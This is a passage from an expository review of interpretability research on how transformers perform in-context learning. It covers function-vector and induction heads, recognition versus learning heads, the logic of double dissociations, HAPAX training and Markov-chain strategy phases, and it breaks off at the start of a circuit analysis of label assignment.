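The researchers propose that the model does this in three stages. Symbol abstraction heads in early layers mark the role of each token, such as "same as the first item". Symbolic induction heads in middle layers predict the role of the next token from the earlier examples. Retrieval heads in later layers then find the token with that role in the current line.

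To find the symbolic induction heads, they used activation patching between pairs of prompts with the same answer. Shortened to one complete example, a pair looks like this:

| Rule | Prompt | Answer | Role of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | *lamp seven lamp, crust violin* | *crust* | First item |
| ABB | *seven lamp lamp, violin crust* | *crust* | Second item |

If a head's output at the end of the prompt contains the token *crust*, patching that output from the second prompt into the first should change nothing, because both answers are *crust*. If the output contains the role instead, the patch should make later layers retrieve the second item, which in the first prompt is *violin*. A head's score is how far the patch shifts the logits from *crust* towards *violin*.

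These scores correlated at only 0.13 with prefix-matching scores, but at 0.82 with FV scores. Yang, Campbell and colleagues conclude that symbolic induction heads and FV heads are essentially the same heads. When they removed the symbolic induction heads in order of score, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. When they removed low-scoring heads from the same layers instead, they had to remove almost all of the model's heads to get this effect.

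The correlation of 0.82 comes from one model, and it covers only one kind of problem because the researchers computed the FV scores on the same ABA and ABB rules. Both scores measure how a head's output changes the answer, while prefix matching measures attention, so the difference between the correlations may partly reflect the type of measurement. The heads' outputs also retained some information about the particular tokens, so they weren't perfectly abstract.

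Even so, the result offers an answer to the main difficulty with Yin and Steinhardt's second conjecture. An FV head with a low score on random tokens could still be doing induction, but over roles. It is less clear how far this extends to other tasks, because in the capitals prompt the role of the next item would have to be "capital of the item before", which only restates the task.

### Finding the labels and choosing between them

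Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, scored attention heads by the direction of their outputs to connect the heads with Pan's distinction between recognition and learning. A model calculates each token's logit as the dot product of the final residual stream with a fixed vector for that token. The vectors for *positive* and *negative* define a plane, which the paper calls the task subspace. Each additional label adds a dimension.

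The recognition score is the length of the part of a head's output that lies in this subspace. The learning score measures how far that part points towards the correct label and away from the others:

recognition(h) = ‖P·a_h‖

learning(h) = average over wrong labels y′ of [ a_h · (w_y − w_y′) ] / ‖P·a_h‖

Here a_h is the head's output at the last token, P projects it onto the subspace, w_y is the vector for the correct label and w_y′ the vector for a wrong one. As a toy example, let the vector for *positive* be (1, 0, 0) and the one for *negative* (0, 1, 0), with *positive* as the correct answer:

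| Head | Output | Part in the label plane | Recognition score | Learning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 3, 1) | (3, 3) | 4.24 | 0 |
| 2 | (0.5, −0.5, 2) | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.71 | 1.41 |

Head 1 makes both labels more likely than other words but doesn't favour either one. Head 2 has a smaller effect in the plane, but all of it favours the correct label. The learning score doesn't depend on the size of this effect, so head 2 would still score 1.41 if its output were ten times smaller.

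Another way to select learning heads is by how much they raise the logit of the correct label. The researchers tried this and mostly found heads that raised the logits of all the labels together, like head 1.

The researchers tested six models with between 3 and 34 billion weights on seven datasets. Two contain film reviews, one contains subjective and objective sentences, and one contains six types of question. The other three contain pairs of statements, and the task is to judge whether one follows from the other. Each prompt had eight examples. In separate tests, the researchers removed the 3% of heads with the highest recognition scores and the 3% with the highest learning scores, then measured accuracy and the share of answers that were valid labels. In Llama-3-8B, averaged over the datasets, removing recognition heads cut the share of valid labels from nearly 100% to about 20%, and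 accuracy fell with it. Removing learning heads lowered accuracy by about 30% but the share of valid labels by only about 10%, so the model still usually answered with a label but often chose the wrong one.

An answer outside the label set can't be correct, so any ablation that makes the model stop using the labels must also lower accuracy. These two measures therefore can't show whether recognition heads also help choose the right label. Tests with altered prompts separate the jobs better, and they show a double dissociation. When the researchers scrambled the letters of the example texts but kept the labels, removing learning heads had little effect, while removing recognition heads still did severe damage. When they kept the texts but replaced the labels with arbitrary tokens such as *0* and *1*, removing recognition heads had little effect, while removing learning heads did about as much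 damage as before.

The second test suggests that the recognition heads are tied to particular labels, but another result is evidence against this. In the Llama models, removing heads selected on film reviews labelled *positive* and *negative* also reduced accuracy to near zero on two of the datasets about statements, which use labels such as *true* and *false*. The heads may deal with ordinary label words in general and less with digits, though the experiments don't establish this.

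### Two meanings of recognition

Yang, Cho and Inoue use "recognition" more narrowly than Pan and colleagues do. In Pan and colleagues' sense, a model that recognises sentiment classification also applies what it learned about sentiment in training. Yang, Cho and Inoue require only that the model find the set of possible labels, so one that answered every film review with *positive* or *negative* at random would have perfect recognition.

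Their "learning" is correspondingly broader. On an ordinary film-review prompt, a head could favour *positive* because training had already associated that word with praise. It would then get a high learning score without using the examples. This possibility is more of a concern because the learning heads attend mainly to the query, while the recognition heads attend more to the example labels. The scrambled prompts provide evidence against it, since removing the learning heads had little effect even though the query was still readable. But that evidence is strong only if the intact model still did better than guessing on those prompts.

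The narrower meaning also explains why learning heads sit in earlier layers than recognition heads, which seems to suggest that the model learns the task before recognising it. Yang, Cho and Inoue checked the residual stream after each layer and found that the correct label overtook the other labels within a few layers, but the labels overtook all other words only much later. Finding the label set in this sense means preparing to output one of the labels, which can happen after the model has worked out which one fits.

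### Disagreements about facts and about definitions

The three studies assign the following parts to attention heads:

| Heads | How the researchers selected them | Effect of removing them | Part assigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads (Yin and Steinhardt) | Attention in repeated random tokens | Above a billion weights, little loss of few-shot accuracy with exclusion; more effect on token-loss difference | Copying tokens |
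| FV heads (Yin and Steinhardt) | Restored answers after shuffled examples | Large loss of few-shot accuracy | Carrying the task |
| Symbolic induction heads (Yang, Campbell and colleagues) | Shifted the answer to another role | Probability of the right answer falls to zero | Predicting the next role |
| Induction heads (Yang, Cho and Inoue) | Attention from the last colon to example labels | Large loss of accuracy, with few answers in the label set | Mostly finding the label set |
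| Recognition heads (Yang, Cho and Inoue) | Large output in the label subspace | Share of answers in the label set falls to about 20% | Finding the label set |
| Learning heads (Yang, Cho and Inoue) | Output favours the correct label | Accuracy falls by about 30%; most answers stay in the label set | Choosing the label |

The conflict over induction heads is mostly about definitions. Yin and Steinhardt found that removing them from larger models did little harm to few-shot accuracy, while Yang, Cho and Inoue found that removing them was about as harmful as removing recognition heads. But Yang, Cho and Inoue selected their induction heads by their attention to example labels and didn't test them on repeated random tokens. FV heads also attend to those labels, so a head that carries the task and never copies a token could count as an induction head in one study and an FV head in the other.

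This definition also makes some overlap between induction heads and recognition heads likely, because a head that gathers information from the labels will often produce output resembling them. In Llama-3-8B, the top 10% of induction heads ranked on average around the top 20% for recognition but only around the top 50% for learning. Yin and Steinhardt reported correlated scores but little overlap between induction heads and FV heads, although Yang, Cho and Inoue say they found a strong overlap.

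Agreeing on terms won't settle the other questions. The two studies had no model in common, so comparing their induction scores directly would require computing both in the same model. It is also unclear whether recognition heads are FV heads. When Yang, Cho and Inoue added the recognition heads' average outputs to prompts without examples, accuracy on the classification tasks rose to about its few-shot level, as one would expect from a function vector. But they selected these heads for their direct effect on the label logits, whereas an FV head can also influence the answer through later layers. For writing a film review with a given sentiment, the learning heads' outputs worked better than the recognition heads' in most models.

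The largest models Yin and Steinhardt tested had about seven billion weights, so their ablations don't show whether much larger models can also perform few-shot tasks without induction heads.

### From double dissociation to separate mechanisms

Yin and Steinhardt conclude that few-shot accuracy and the token-loss difference measure different things. Neuropsychologists use similar reasoning to infer separate mental processes from the effects of brain damage. Applied to attention heads, the argument has two premises and two conclusions:

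1. Removing FV heads lowers few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads does, while removing induction heads lowers the token-loss difference more.
2. If both measures depended on one mechanism, whichever ablation damaged it more would give the lower value on both measures.
3. Few-shot accuracy and the token-loss difference therefore depend on at least two mechanisms.
4. One of these mechanisms belongs to the FV heads and the other to the induction heads.

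Chance can produce the pattern in the first premise. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes a single-mechanism network that shows apparent double dissociations when damaged. These dissociations are the extremes of a bell curve, so anyone who examines enough damaged networks will find some. Yin and Steinhardt mostly avoided this problem by selecting heads by score before measuring the damage, using random heads as a control, and averaging over many tasks in 12 models.

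They also avoid what Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, calls a resource artefact. Suppose patient A has mild brain damage and is better at task 1 than task 2, while patient B has severe damage and is better at task 2 than task 1. This looks like a double dissociation, but if A is better than B at both tasks, the two tasks could depend on the same resource in different ways. Yin and Steinhardt compare the two ablations on each measure separately, so a double dissociation requires that the ablation that does more damage on one measure does less on the other.

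The second premise is more doubtful. Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, argued that a single process can mimic a double dissociation, and they returned to the subject in *What can we infer from double dissociations?* (2003). A reply in the same journal issue, by Kadlec and van Rooij, in *Beyond Existence*, sets out the mathematics. If p is how well the single process works, performance on the two tasks is:

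t₁ = g₁(p), t₂ = g₂(p)

If both functions increase with p, the ablation that leaves less of p gives the lower value on both tasks, and the second premise holds. If one function increases and the other decreases, the order of the ablations can reverse between the tasks even though both depend on a single process. This could happen with attention heads, because removing a head other than an induction head usually made the token-loss difference larger in Olsson and colleagues' ablations. General damage could therefore lower few-shot accuracy while raising the token-loss difference.

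Dunn and Kirsner's solution is to look for a reversed association, in which the two tasks change together in one comparison and in opposite directions in another. Made-up numbers show how this could work for attention heads:

| Model | Few-shot accuracy | Token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 80% | 0.40 |
| Without induction heads | 75% | 0.20 |
| Without FV heads | 40% | 0.35 |

Removing induction heads lowers both accuracy and the token-loss difference. Removing FV heads instead gives lower accuracy but a higher token-loss difference than removing induction heads does. Differences in p alone cannot explain all three rows if each measure only rises or only falls with p, because the model without induction heads falls between the other two in accuracy but has the lowest token-loss difference.

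Yin and Steinhardt didn't test for this pattern, but their larger models would show it if removing induction heads lowered both measures at least slightly. Even then, the token-loss difference may not keep moving in one direction as damage increases. Moderate damage can raise it, but a model too damaged to predict anything would gain nothing from context and score zero. A single mechanism is therefore hard to rule out completely, although it would need an unusual curve to fit the results.

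The step from two mechanisms to two particular groups of heads faces a different objection. Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, studied a network that reads words through their meanings and has no separable components. Damage to the connections leading forward from the written word hurt abstract words more, and damage to the recurrent connections, which feed activity back into the network, hurt concrete words more. According to *Commentary on Thomas*, this happened because concrete words had more features of meaning in the network, so they made better use of the recurrent connections and depended less on the forward ones. Neither set of connections was reserved for one kind of word.

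Bullinaria thinks this result differs from his own view mainly in terminology. He concludes that networks without modules produce only single dissociations, once one excludes artefacts of very small networks and controls for confounds such as how often each item occurs in training. Without that control, general damage to such a network can produce a strong double dissociation between common items that break the usual pattern and rare items that follow it. One could call Plaut's two sets of connections modules, but they still wouldn't be one for concrete words and one for abstract words.

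Exclusion keeps overlap between a model's top induction heads and top FV heads from blurring the comparison, but it doesn't answer Plaut's objection. The two groups could still be parts of one system, with few-shot accuracy depending more on one part and the token-loss difference more on the other. The correlated scores and the heads that change type during training fit this possibility. Exclusion also makes the groups look more separate than they are in the intact model, because it sets aside the heads that rank high on both scores.

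Nor do two mechanisms have to be independent. Kadlec and van Rooij show that even a reversed association can come from two processes when one determines the other. Suppose p₂ = −p₁², and performance on the two tasks is:

t₁ = p₁ + p₂ = p₁ − p₁², t₂ = p₂ = −p₁²

As p₁ rises from 0 to 0.5, performance on one task (t₁) rises and performance on the other (t₂) falls. Above 0.5, both fall. The tasks show a reversed association, meaning that performance on them is negatively related over one range and positively related over another, even though p₁ determines every other quantity. Similarly, function vector (FV) heads could be distinct from induction heads and still depend on information that induction heads supply.

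The cognitive scientist Nick Chater concludes that double dissociation isn't a reliable general method for discovering cognitive structure, so researchers have to judge each case alongside other evidence. Some of that evidence is easier to get in language models. Researchers can add the outputs of FV heads to the model's activations as it processes a prompt without examples, and see it do the task. They learn more about what those heads contribute this way than by removing them.

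## Whether the mechanisms arise separately in training

Ablations and added vectors show what the parts of a trained model do, but not whether one part had to develop before another could. Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads appear just as the token-loss difference jumped, and Yin and Steinhardt saw many FV heads start out as induction heads. Both observations suggest that a model learns to copy first and that its other in-context abilities depend on copying. An ordinary training run can't confirm that dependence, because the model learns copying and the other abilities from the same text at the same time. Researchers have to change the training and see which abilities still develop.

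### Training without a reward for copying

Şahin and colleagues did this with a method they call HAPAX. Training normally adjusts a model's weights to reduce the loss at every token. HAPAX leaves tokens that an induction head could have predicted out of the loss, so training doesn't reward copying them.

The rule looks at pairs of neighbouring tokens. Position t is left out of the loss if the same pair has already occurred in the same window of text:

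(x_{i−1}, x_i) = (x_{t−1}, x_t) for some earlier position i

The loss is then the average over the set U of remaining positions:

L = −(1/|U|) · Σ_{t ∈ U} log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1})

In the string *lamp seven crust violin moss lamp seven*, the second *seven* doesn't count, because *seven* has already followed *lamp*. The second *lamp* counts because it follows *moss*, which hasn't appeared before, so an induction head could not have predicted it. Tokens that don't count stay in the model's input, and the model can still use them to predict later ones.

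The researchers trained two models with a billion weights each on the same text, starting from the same random weights. They trained one in the ordinary way and the other with HAPAX, which left 31.7% of the tokens out of the loss.

They had tried more direct methods first. When they penalised the attention pattern of induction heads, the model learned to copy by attending to a neighbouring position instead. In a smaller model, they reset every head whose prefix-matching score rose above 0.3, and the model ended up with three times as many induction heads as usual. Training kept producing copying as long as it helped the model predict the text.

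HAPAX greatly reduced copying but did not eliminate it. In one test, the models saw 25 random tokens, followed by the first 24 again, and had to predict the last. At the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. The HAPAX model also did worse on extractive tasks, such as choosing the first of three listed words, where it scored 19.1% and the ordinary model scored 94.9%.

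A model that learns from a third fewer tokens might copy badly just because it has had less training. To check this, the researchers trained another model, leaving out the same number of tokens from each window but choosing them at random. After 5,000 steps, it completed 93.5% of the random strings, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for the HAPAX model. The HAPAX model therefore copied badly because of which tokens were left out, not how many. The control run ended at that point, about a quarter of the way through the main runs. It covers the period when copying normally appears, but it can't show how random masking would have affected other abilities by the end.

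### Abstractive tasks without much copying

If other forms of ICL depended on the early burst of copying, the HAPAX model should have done badly on abstractive tasks. Şahin and colleagues tested 34 of them with five examples per prompt. They also ran a target-excluded version, in which none of the examples had the same answer as the query. The percentages below are average accuracies:

| Tasks | Ordinary model | HAPAX model | Ordinary model, target excluded | HAPAX model, target excluded |
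|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and spelling (8) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Facts and sequences (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translation (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Classifying or answering whole sentences (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
| All (34) | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

With ordinary prompts, the two models performed almost equally well. The HAPAX model did significantly better on 13 tasks and worse on nine. With the target excluded, it did better on 26 and worse on two. It also did better with five examples than with one on most tasks, so it was using the prompt and not only what it had memorized in training.

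However, the target-excluded result overstates the HAPAX model's advantage. Excluding the target removes the benefit of copying, as intended, but it also rewards a model that avoids repeating words from the prompt. Suppose a task has only two labels, *positive* and *negative*, and the right answer is *positive*. All five examples must be labelled *negative*, so a model that merely prefers a word it hasn't just seen will answer correctly.

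The HAPAX models seem to have this preference. When the comparison was repeated with models of 2.8 billion weights, the larger HAPAX model scored 28.8% on sentiment with ordinary prompts but 86.7% when the prompt left out every example with the right label. Removing those examples should make classification harder, so the large improvement suggests that the model was avoiding the labels in the prompt.

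Tasks on which exclusion makes no difference give clearer evidence, since their answers rarely appear among the examples. The HAPAX model scored 78.2% on putting verbs into the past tense, against 55.3% for the ordinary model, and 76.6% on forming plurals, against 63.9%. On capitals, it scored 42.3% with either kind of prompt, while the ordinary model scored about 30%. Some of this advantage may still come from not copying wrong answers. But the HAPAX model would not have reached these scores if abstractive ICL needed strong copying to develop.

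Many of the absolute scores were very low. Neither model got more than 3% of antonyms right, and accuracy on translation from Polish stayed near 2%. Similar scores are weak evidence when both models fail, so the conclusion rests mainly on the easier tasks.

The other training runs gave the same overall result. The larger HAPAX model averaged 25.2% on ordinary prompts, against 23.0% for its counterpart. The main comparison used one random seed for each billion-weight model, but the researchers trained two more pairs with different seeds, hardware and number format. In these pairs, the ordinary model's token-loss difference peaked at 0.45 nats around step 1,600. Accuracy on target-excluded prompts stayed below 3% until step 3,000, then rose in both the ordinary and the HAPAX models. Abstractive ICL therefore appeared well after the jump in the ordinary models, and at about the same time in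 the HAPAX models, which had no jump.

A stricter version of HAPAX also left out pairs that only resembled an earlier pair, such as the same word with and without a leading space. It removed 52.5% of the tokens and cut accuracy on random strings by 89%. Average accuracy on ordinary abstractive prompts fell to 10.9%, so this model lost more than the ability to copy. It still named 29.1% of capitals correctly, almost the same as the ordinary model, and did better on translation.

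### What happened to the jump

Unlike abstractive accuracy, the token-loss difference jumped in the ordinary model but worsened over training in the HAPAX model. Şahin and colleagues then recomputed the difference using only texts in which copying could predict neither the 50th nor the 500th token. On these texts, the ordinary model showed no jump, and the two models did not differ significantly. The sudden improvement that Olsson and colleagues took as a sign of ICL in general was therefore mostly an improvement in copying.

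Fewer heads also learned prefix matching in the HAPAX model. In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8 at some point, most of them suddenly. In the HAPAX model, only one did, and it took about 1,800 steps to develop. The HAPAX model's heads often did not copy the right token when they attended to it. Of its ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, six made the correct token less likely, compared with two of the top ten in the ordinary model.

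Some prefix matching may survive because it needs little training. The researchers took the output of an early layer from the ordinary model at step 5,000, when that layer already contained a previous-token head, and inserted it into the same model at its random starting weights. The highest prefix-matching score rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The heads that responded most were also among the top five at the end of training. Some heads therefore have a slight tendency to match prefixes even at random weights, which appears once another head supplies the previous token.

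FV heads still developed under HAPAX, as did the concept heads that copy whole words. Removing FV heads also hurt performance on abstractive tasks more than removing heads with high prefix-matching scores. This counts against the idea that FV heads can develop only from strong induction heads. It doesn't rule out a weaker form of Yin and Steinhardt's conjecture, in which a head needs only a slight tendency to match before it develops another function. Testing that would require tracking individual heads through HAPAX training to see what each FV head did earlier.

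The two kinds of head may still depend on the same earlier step. Ablating two previous-token heads reduced the ordinary model's accuracy almost to zero. The HAPAX model lost accuracy more gradually as the researchers removed more of these heads, which suggests that it relied on them less. HAPAX removes the reward for copying, but attending to the previous token has other uses, such as assembling a word from its pieces. The experiment is therefore better evidence that abstractive ICL can develop without strong copying than that it can develop without the components that make copying possible.

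### Four ways to continue a sequence

Nobody can list the tasks in natural text, so Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) used artificial sequences in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*. For these sequences, they could calculate what a model should predict if it recognises a task and what it should predict if it learns one. Park, Lubana and colleagues (2025) had introduced this training task in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* and found four competing strategies in transformers trained on it.

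The sequences come from Markov chains. A Markov chain moves between a fixed set of states, and the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. Gibson and colleagues used chains with ten states. Before training, they drew K sets of transition probabilities at random and fixed them. Each training sequence came from one of these K chains. The transformer had to predict every next state without any indication of which chain had produced the sequence.

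A smaller case shows how the four strategies differ. Suppose there are two states, A and B, and a model has seen only two chains in training, both equally common. The first chain switches state with probability 0.8 at each step, and the second with probability 0.3. The sequence so far is A B A B A.

| Strategy | Evidence it uses | Probability that B comes next |
|---|---|---|
| Counting states | Two of the five states are B | 0.40 |
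| Counting transitions | B followed A both times | 1.00 |
| Recognising the chain from its states | Both chains produce A and B equally often | 0.55 |
| Recognising the chain from its transitions | All four steps were switches | 0.79 |

The last figure follows from Bayes' rule. A chain that switches with probability 0.8 produces four switches in a row with probability 0.8⁴ = 0.4096, and a chain that switches with probability 0.3 does so with probability 0.3⁴ = 0.0081. Since the chains were equally likely at the start, the first now has weight 0.4096 / (0.4096 + 0.0081), or about 0.98. The predicted probability of another switch is then 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.3, or about 0.79. How often each state occurs doesn't distinguish the chains, so a model that uses only those frequencies weights them equally and predicts 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55.

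A prediction of 1 after two observations is plainly overconfident. The counting strategy that Gibson and colleagues used as a reference adds one to the count of every possible transition:

p(next is τ | current is μ) = (m + 1) / (n + C)

Here m is the number of times τ has followed μ, n is the number of transitions out of μ, and C is the number of states. After A B A B A, this gives (2 + 1) / (2 + 2) = 0.75.

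Recognition works better than counting when the sequence is short and comes from a familiar chain, because the model only has to choose between stored possibilities. With 128 chains of ten states, recognition from transitions came close to its best performance after about 100 states. Recognition from states alone needed about 1,000. Counting transitions needed about 10,000 to match recognition from transitions.

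Counting works better on an unfamiliar chain. Suppose a new chain switches half the time. As the sequence grows, the estimate from counting approaches the correct probability of 0.5. The recognising model can only put more weight on the known chain that fits better, which switches with probability 0.3. It ends up putting nearly all its weight on this wrong chain, and more data doesn't correct the error.

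### Two circuits with a common first step

Gibson and colleagues trained transformers with two layers and one attention head per layer. Throughout training, they compared the networks' predictions with those of the four strategies. At almost every point, the predictions were close to those of one strategy. Each strategy had its own region of training time and K, which the researchers call a phase.

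Every network began by counting states. With few chains, it then learned to recognise them from their states and gradually shifted to using transitions. With more chains, it switched abruptly to counting transitions. With an intermediate number, it counted transitions for a while and later began recognising the chains instead.

To find the circuit behind each phase, the researchers mean-ablated the connections between components one at a time. After a few adjustments, networks that kept only the important connections retained much of their performance.

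Counting transitions uses an induction circuit, in which the first layer supplies each position with the previous state. At the final A of A B A B A, the second-layer head attends to both positions that follow an earlier A and averages the states there, which gives the transition frequencies. On this task, pattern copying therefore learns a new chain from the context, although it can only predict states that have already appeared.

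Recognising a chain from its transitions begins with the same step. The first attention head again supplies the previous state, but the first MLP now turns each pair of neighbouring states into a vector. The second attention head averages these vectors over the whole sequence without looking for matches. The last MLP combines the average with the current state to make the prediction:

φ_n = (1/n) · Σ λ(s_{i−1}, s_i)

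prediction = ψ(s_n, φ_n)

The function λ represents the first layer's computation, ψ represents the last MLP, and φ is what Gibson and colleagues call the task vector.

The MLP matters because simple averaging would lose the order of the states. If the vector for a pair were the sum of a vector for its first state and a vector for its second, the pairs AB and BA would have the same average as AA and BB, since each set has one A and one B in each position. A network then couldn't distinguish a chain that always switches states from one that often stays in the same state. With a nonlinear λ, the vector for AB isn't a sum of separate vectors for its two states, so the average retains information about transitions.

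The researchers tested the task vector with activation patching. In a network trained on 128 chains, they took the second attention head's output on a sequence from one chain and inserted it into a sequence from another. The network then predicted the next state from the second sequence's current state, but with the first chain's transition probabilities. The vector had transferred the choice of chain without the current state, much as Hendel's vectors carry a task without its query.

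The researchers also tested whether the vector contains the sequence's transition frequencies or information about which stored chain likely produced the sequence. They trained linear decoders to extract each from the vector. They found strong evidence of the chain's identity when K was small enough for the width of the network, but never comparable evidence of the frequencies. The task vectors in the recognition phase therefore seem to point to stored transition probabilities, as the address interpretation predicts.

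### Why counting transitions appears suddenly

Neither part of the induction circuit is much use without the other, so it isn't obvious how training begins to form either one. Gibson and colleagues studied this problem in a simplified network with two parameters that both start at zero. δ is how strongly the first layer attends to the previous state, and β is how strongly the second layer attends to matches.

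If the benefit depended only on the product βδ, a network starting at zero would have no reason to increase either one. The researchers found two small statistical effects that push them upwards:

- A random chain is slightly more likely than chance to return to the state it has just left, so attending to the previous state helps a little on its own, which raises δ.
- Before the first layer focuses on the previous state, it averages over all the states so far, including the current position. Even this blurred average contains a faint trace of which states tend to follow which, and the trace raises β.

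Once both values are large enough, each increases the benefit of the other, and the loss drops sharply. The researchers confirmed part of this account by replacing the second-to-last state of each sequence with a random draw, which removed the first effect. As predicted, δ then grew with the square of training time instead of in proportion to it.

This gives another reason for the abruptness Olsson and colleagues observed, alongside the sudden change Lavie and colleagues found in previous-token attention. In both accounts, the sudden jump reflects how the circuit forms and doesn't require several abilities to appear together.

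### Two thresholds in the number of chains

The strategy the networks use depends on the number of training chains and changes at two separate points. With fewer than about 94 chains, the networks never learned to count transitions. Near this threshold, networks trained with identical settings but different seeds could have either outcome. Of 64 networks trained on 94 chains, some learned to count transitions early, others had not learned to after 50,000 steps, and few fell in between.

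Gibson and colleagues explain this as a race. Suppose the network's prediction mixes the outputs of two circuits, a and b:

p = θ · p_a + (1 − θ) · p_b

The share θ rises when circuit a gives the correct state a higher probability than circuit b. But θ also scales the training signal that circuit a receives, and 1 − θ scales the signal for circuit b. A small early lead therefore speeds up learning in the leading circuit and slows it in the other, even if the other would have been better in the end. Recognition takes longer to learn when there are more chains, while the time needed to learn to count transitions stays about the same.

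If this is right, changing how fast either circuit is learned should move the threshold, and it did. Reducing the learning rate for previous-state attention to a tenth of its usual value roughly doubled the threshold. Giving the network the identity of the chain that produced each sequence made recognition easier to learn and raised the threshold about tenfold. Neither change restricted what the network could represent, so both results support an explanation based on learning speed.

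The other threshold, at about 7,000 chains, concerns capacity. Below it, a network that has learned to count transitions eventually switches to recognition because that gives a lower loss on the training chains, but it then does worse on new chains. Above it, the network keeps counting indefinitely, apparently because it can't store enough transition probabilities for recognition to give a lower loss.

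This second figure is an extrapolation. The researchers measured how long counting lasted before the training loss fell below the lowest loss that counting could achieve, and found that this time increased roughly as 1/(7,000 − K)². Another estimate, based on the share of chains that a network had memorised, was about 5,000. No finite training run can confirm that a network never switches, and the researchers present the threshold as a hypothesis.

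In a simplified version of the recognition circuit, removing one hidden layer from the last MLP cut the capacity threshold by a factor of ten, while adding a layer to the first MLP barely changed it. Turning a task vector back into the right transition probabilities seems to be harder than telling the chains apart.

### A recognition circuit that learns

In the results so far, the induction circuit learns a new chain from the sequence, while the circuit with a task vector recognises one from its training data. Gibson and colleagues found that this match between circuit and strategy depends on the training data and the size of the network.

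They trained the stripped-down recognition circuit, which can't form an induction head, on increasing numbers of chains. A ten-state chain has 100 transition probabilities. When the task vector had about 100 numbers or more and the training chains were diverse enough, the circuit predicted new chains almost as well as counting transitions does. It was now reading the transition frequencies from the task vector instead of looking up stored chains.

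When trained on few chains, the same circuit memorized them and failed on new ones, even when its task vector was wide enough to hold all the frequencies. The full transformer behaved similarly. Forcing its second attention layer to average uniformly kept it from forming an induction circuit, but it still went through all four phases when its residual stream was wide enough.

A successful transplant of a task vector doesn't show whether a model recognised the task or learned it. Finding the circuit doesn't show this either, since the same circuit can do both. The better evidence in the Markov experiments came from testing the networks on chains they had never seen and from decoding the contents of the vector.

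### Competition, cooperation and transience

Research on competing strategies predates the Markov experiments. Gibson and colleagues cite, among other precursors, a 2023 paper by Raventós, Paul and colleagues that linked the diversity of training tasks to a non-Bayesian form of ICL on regression problems. Task diversity has remained the main variable in this work, including in Goddard and colleagues' experiments on linear functions.

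Park and colleagues then showed that, besides diversity, the length of the context and the amount of training could each change which of their four algorithms dominated, sometimes abruptly. They used this to explain why ICL can be transient, meaning that a network acquires it and then loses it with further training. In their account, this happens because one algorithm overtakes another, not because the network loses a general ability. They concluded that ICL is best seen as a mixture of algorithms instead of "a monolithic capability", and that general claims about it may not hold in every setting.

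The intermediate networks in Gibson's experiments show such a reversal. Their predictions on new chains improve suddenly and later get worse, while their predictions on the training chains keep improving. A researcher who tested only the training chains would therefore miss the loss of ICL.

Competing strategies can also share parts. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) call a mixture of competition and cooperation "coopetition", and Şahin and colleagues cite them as showing that competing strategies can reuse the same induction heads during training. Similarly, when a network in the Markov studies moves from counting transitions to using them to recognise chains, its first layer can keep attending to the previous state while its second layer changes from matching to averaging. The later strategy can therefore reuse the first layer, even though the two strategies compete to determine the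 prediction.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, treat the choice of strategy as a rational trade-off. In the Markov task, recognition predicts familiar chains better than counting transitions does, but the network has to store every chain. Counting requires no stored chains, so the storage it needs doesn't grow with the number of chains, K. Recognition needs more storage as K grows, while its advantage over counting in a long sequence stays modest.

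Near the lower threshold, the 64 networks learned different strategies despite having identical settings. If a rational trade-off alone determined which strategy a network learned, identical settings should usually lead to the same one, so the split shows that chance differences early in training also matter. The trade-off and race explanations are compatible if the trade-off sets the general pattern and the race determines the outcome when the strategies are about equally good.

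### From small networks to language models

Researchers can run tests on small networks that they can't run on a language model. Gibson and colleagues knew every chain their networks had seen, could calculate the ideal prediction for each strategy, and could train dozens of copies with one thing changed. They showed that recognition and learning from context can have separate circuits, that either can develop first depending on the data, and that a network can replace one with the other. Any theory of language models has to allow for these possibilities.

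These small-network experiments don't show which of these outcomes occurs in a language model. Each network had a single attention head per layer, so matching and averaging had to compete for the only head in the second layer. A model with hundreds of heads has room for both, and the finding that induction heads and FV heads coexist suggests that it does both. The thresholds of 94 and 7,000 come from one size of network and one kind of data, and there is no obvious way to count the tasks in ordinary text to compare with those thresholds.

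The tasks also differ in where the answer comes from. In a Markov sequence, the next state has nearly always appeared before, so copying can be enough to learn a new chain, whereas in the capitals prompt *Cairo* has to come from the weights. The Markov task also doesn't require a model to combine general knowledge with an arbitrary new label, as it does when it recognises an unfamiliar review as praise and applies that label.

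Some results also depend on details of the network. The four phases still appeared after many changes to the architecture and data, although a one-layer network could not use transitions. The theory of how long the induction circuit takes to form was less robust. It correctly predicted the effect of sequence length for networks with simple position encoding and a basic training method, but failed for networks with rotary position encoding, which the study's main transformer uses.

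HAPAX, by contrast, uses natural text and much larger models, but it doesn't show which tasks were new to them or what an ideal recogniser would have answered. Strong copying need not come first in either line of work. In the Markov networks with few chains, recognition develops without any induction circuit, and in the HAPAX models, FV heads develop with only weak induction heads. Connecting the two more closely would require finding the steps of the recognition circuit in a language model: encoding pairs, averaging them and decoding the result. Gibson and colleagues point out that researchers have found task vectors in such models but not yet the complete circuit that produces and uses them.

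## How the parts work together on a single prompt

Gao and Gao looked for a complete circuit for one task, labelling sentences with arbitrary words such as *foo* and *bar*. They worked mainly with Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion weights, and repeated many of their tests in SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Applied to the film reviews, the process they describe has five parts:

1. Writer heads add the class of each example review (praise or complaint) to the residual stream at its label.
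2. At the final arrow, query heads add the class of the last review.
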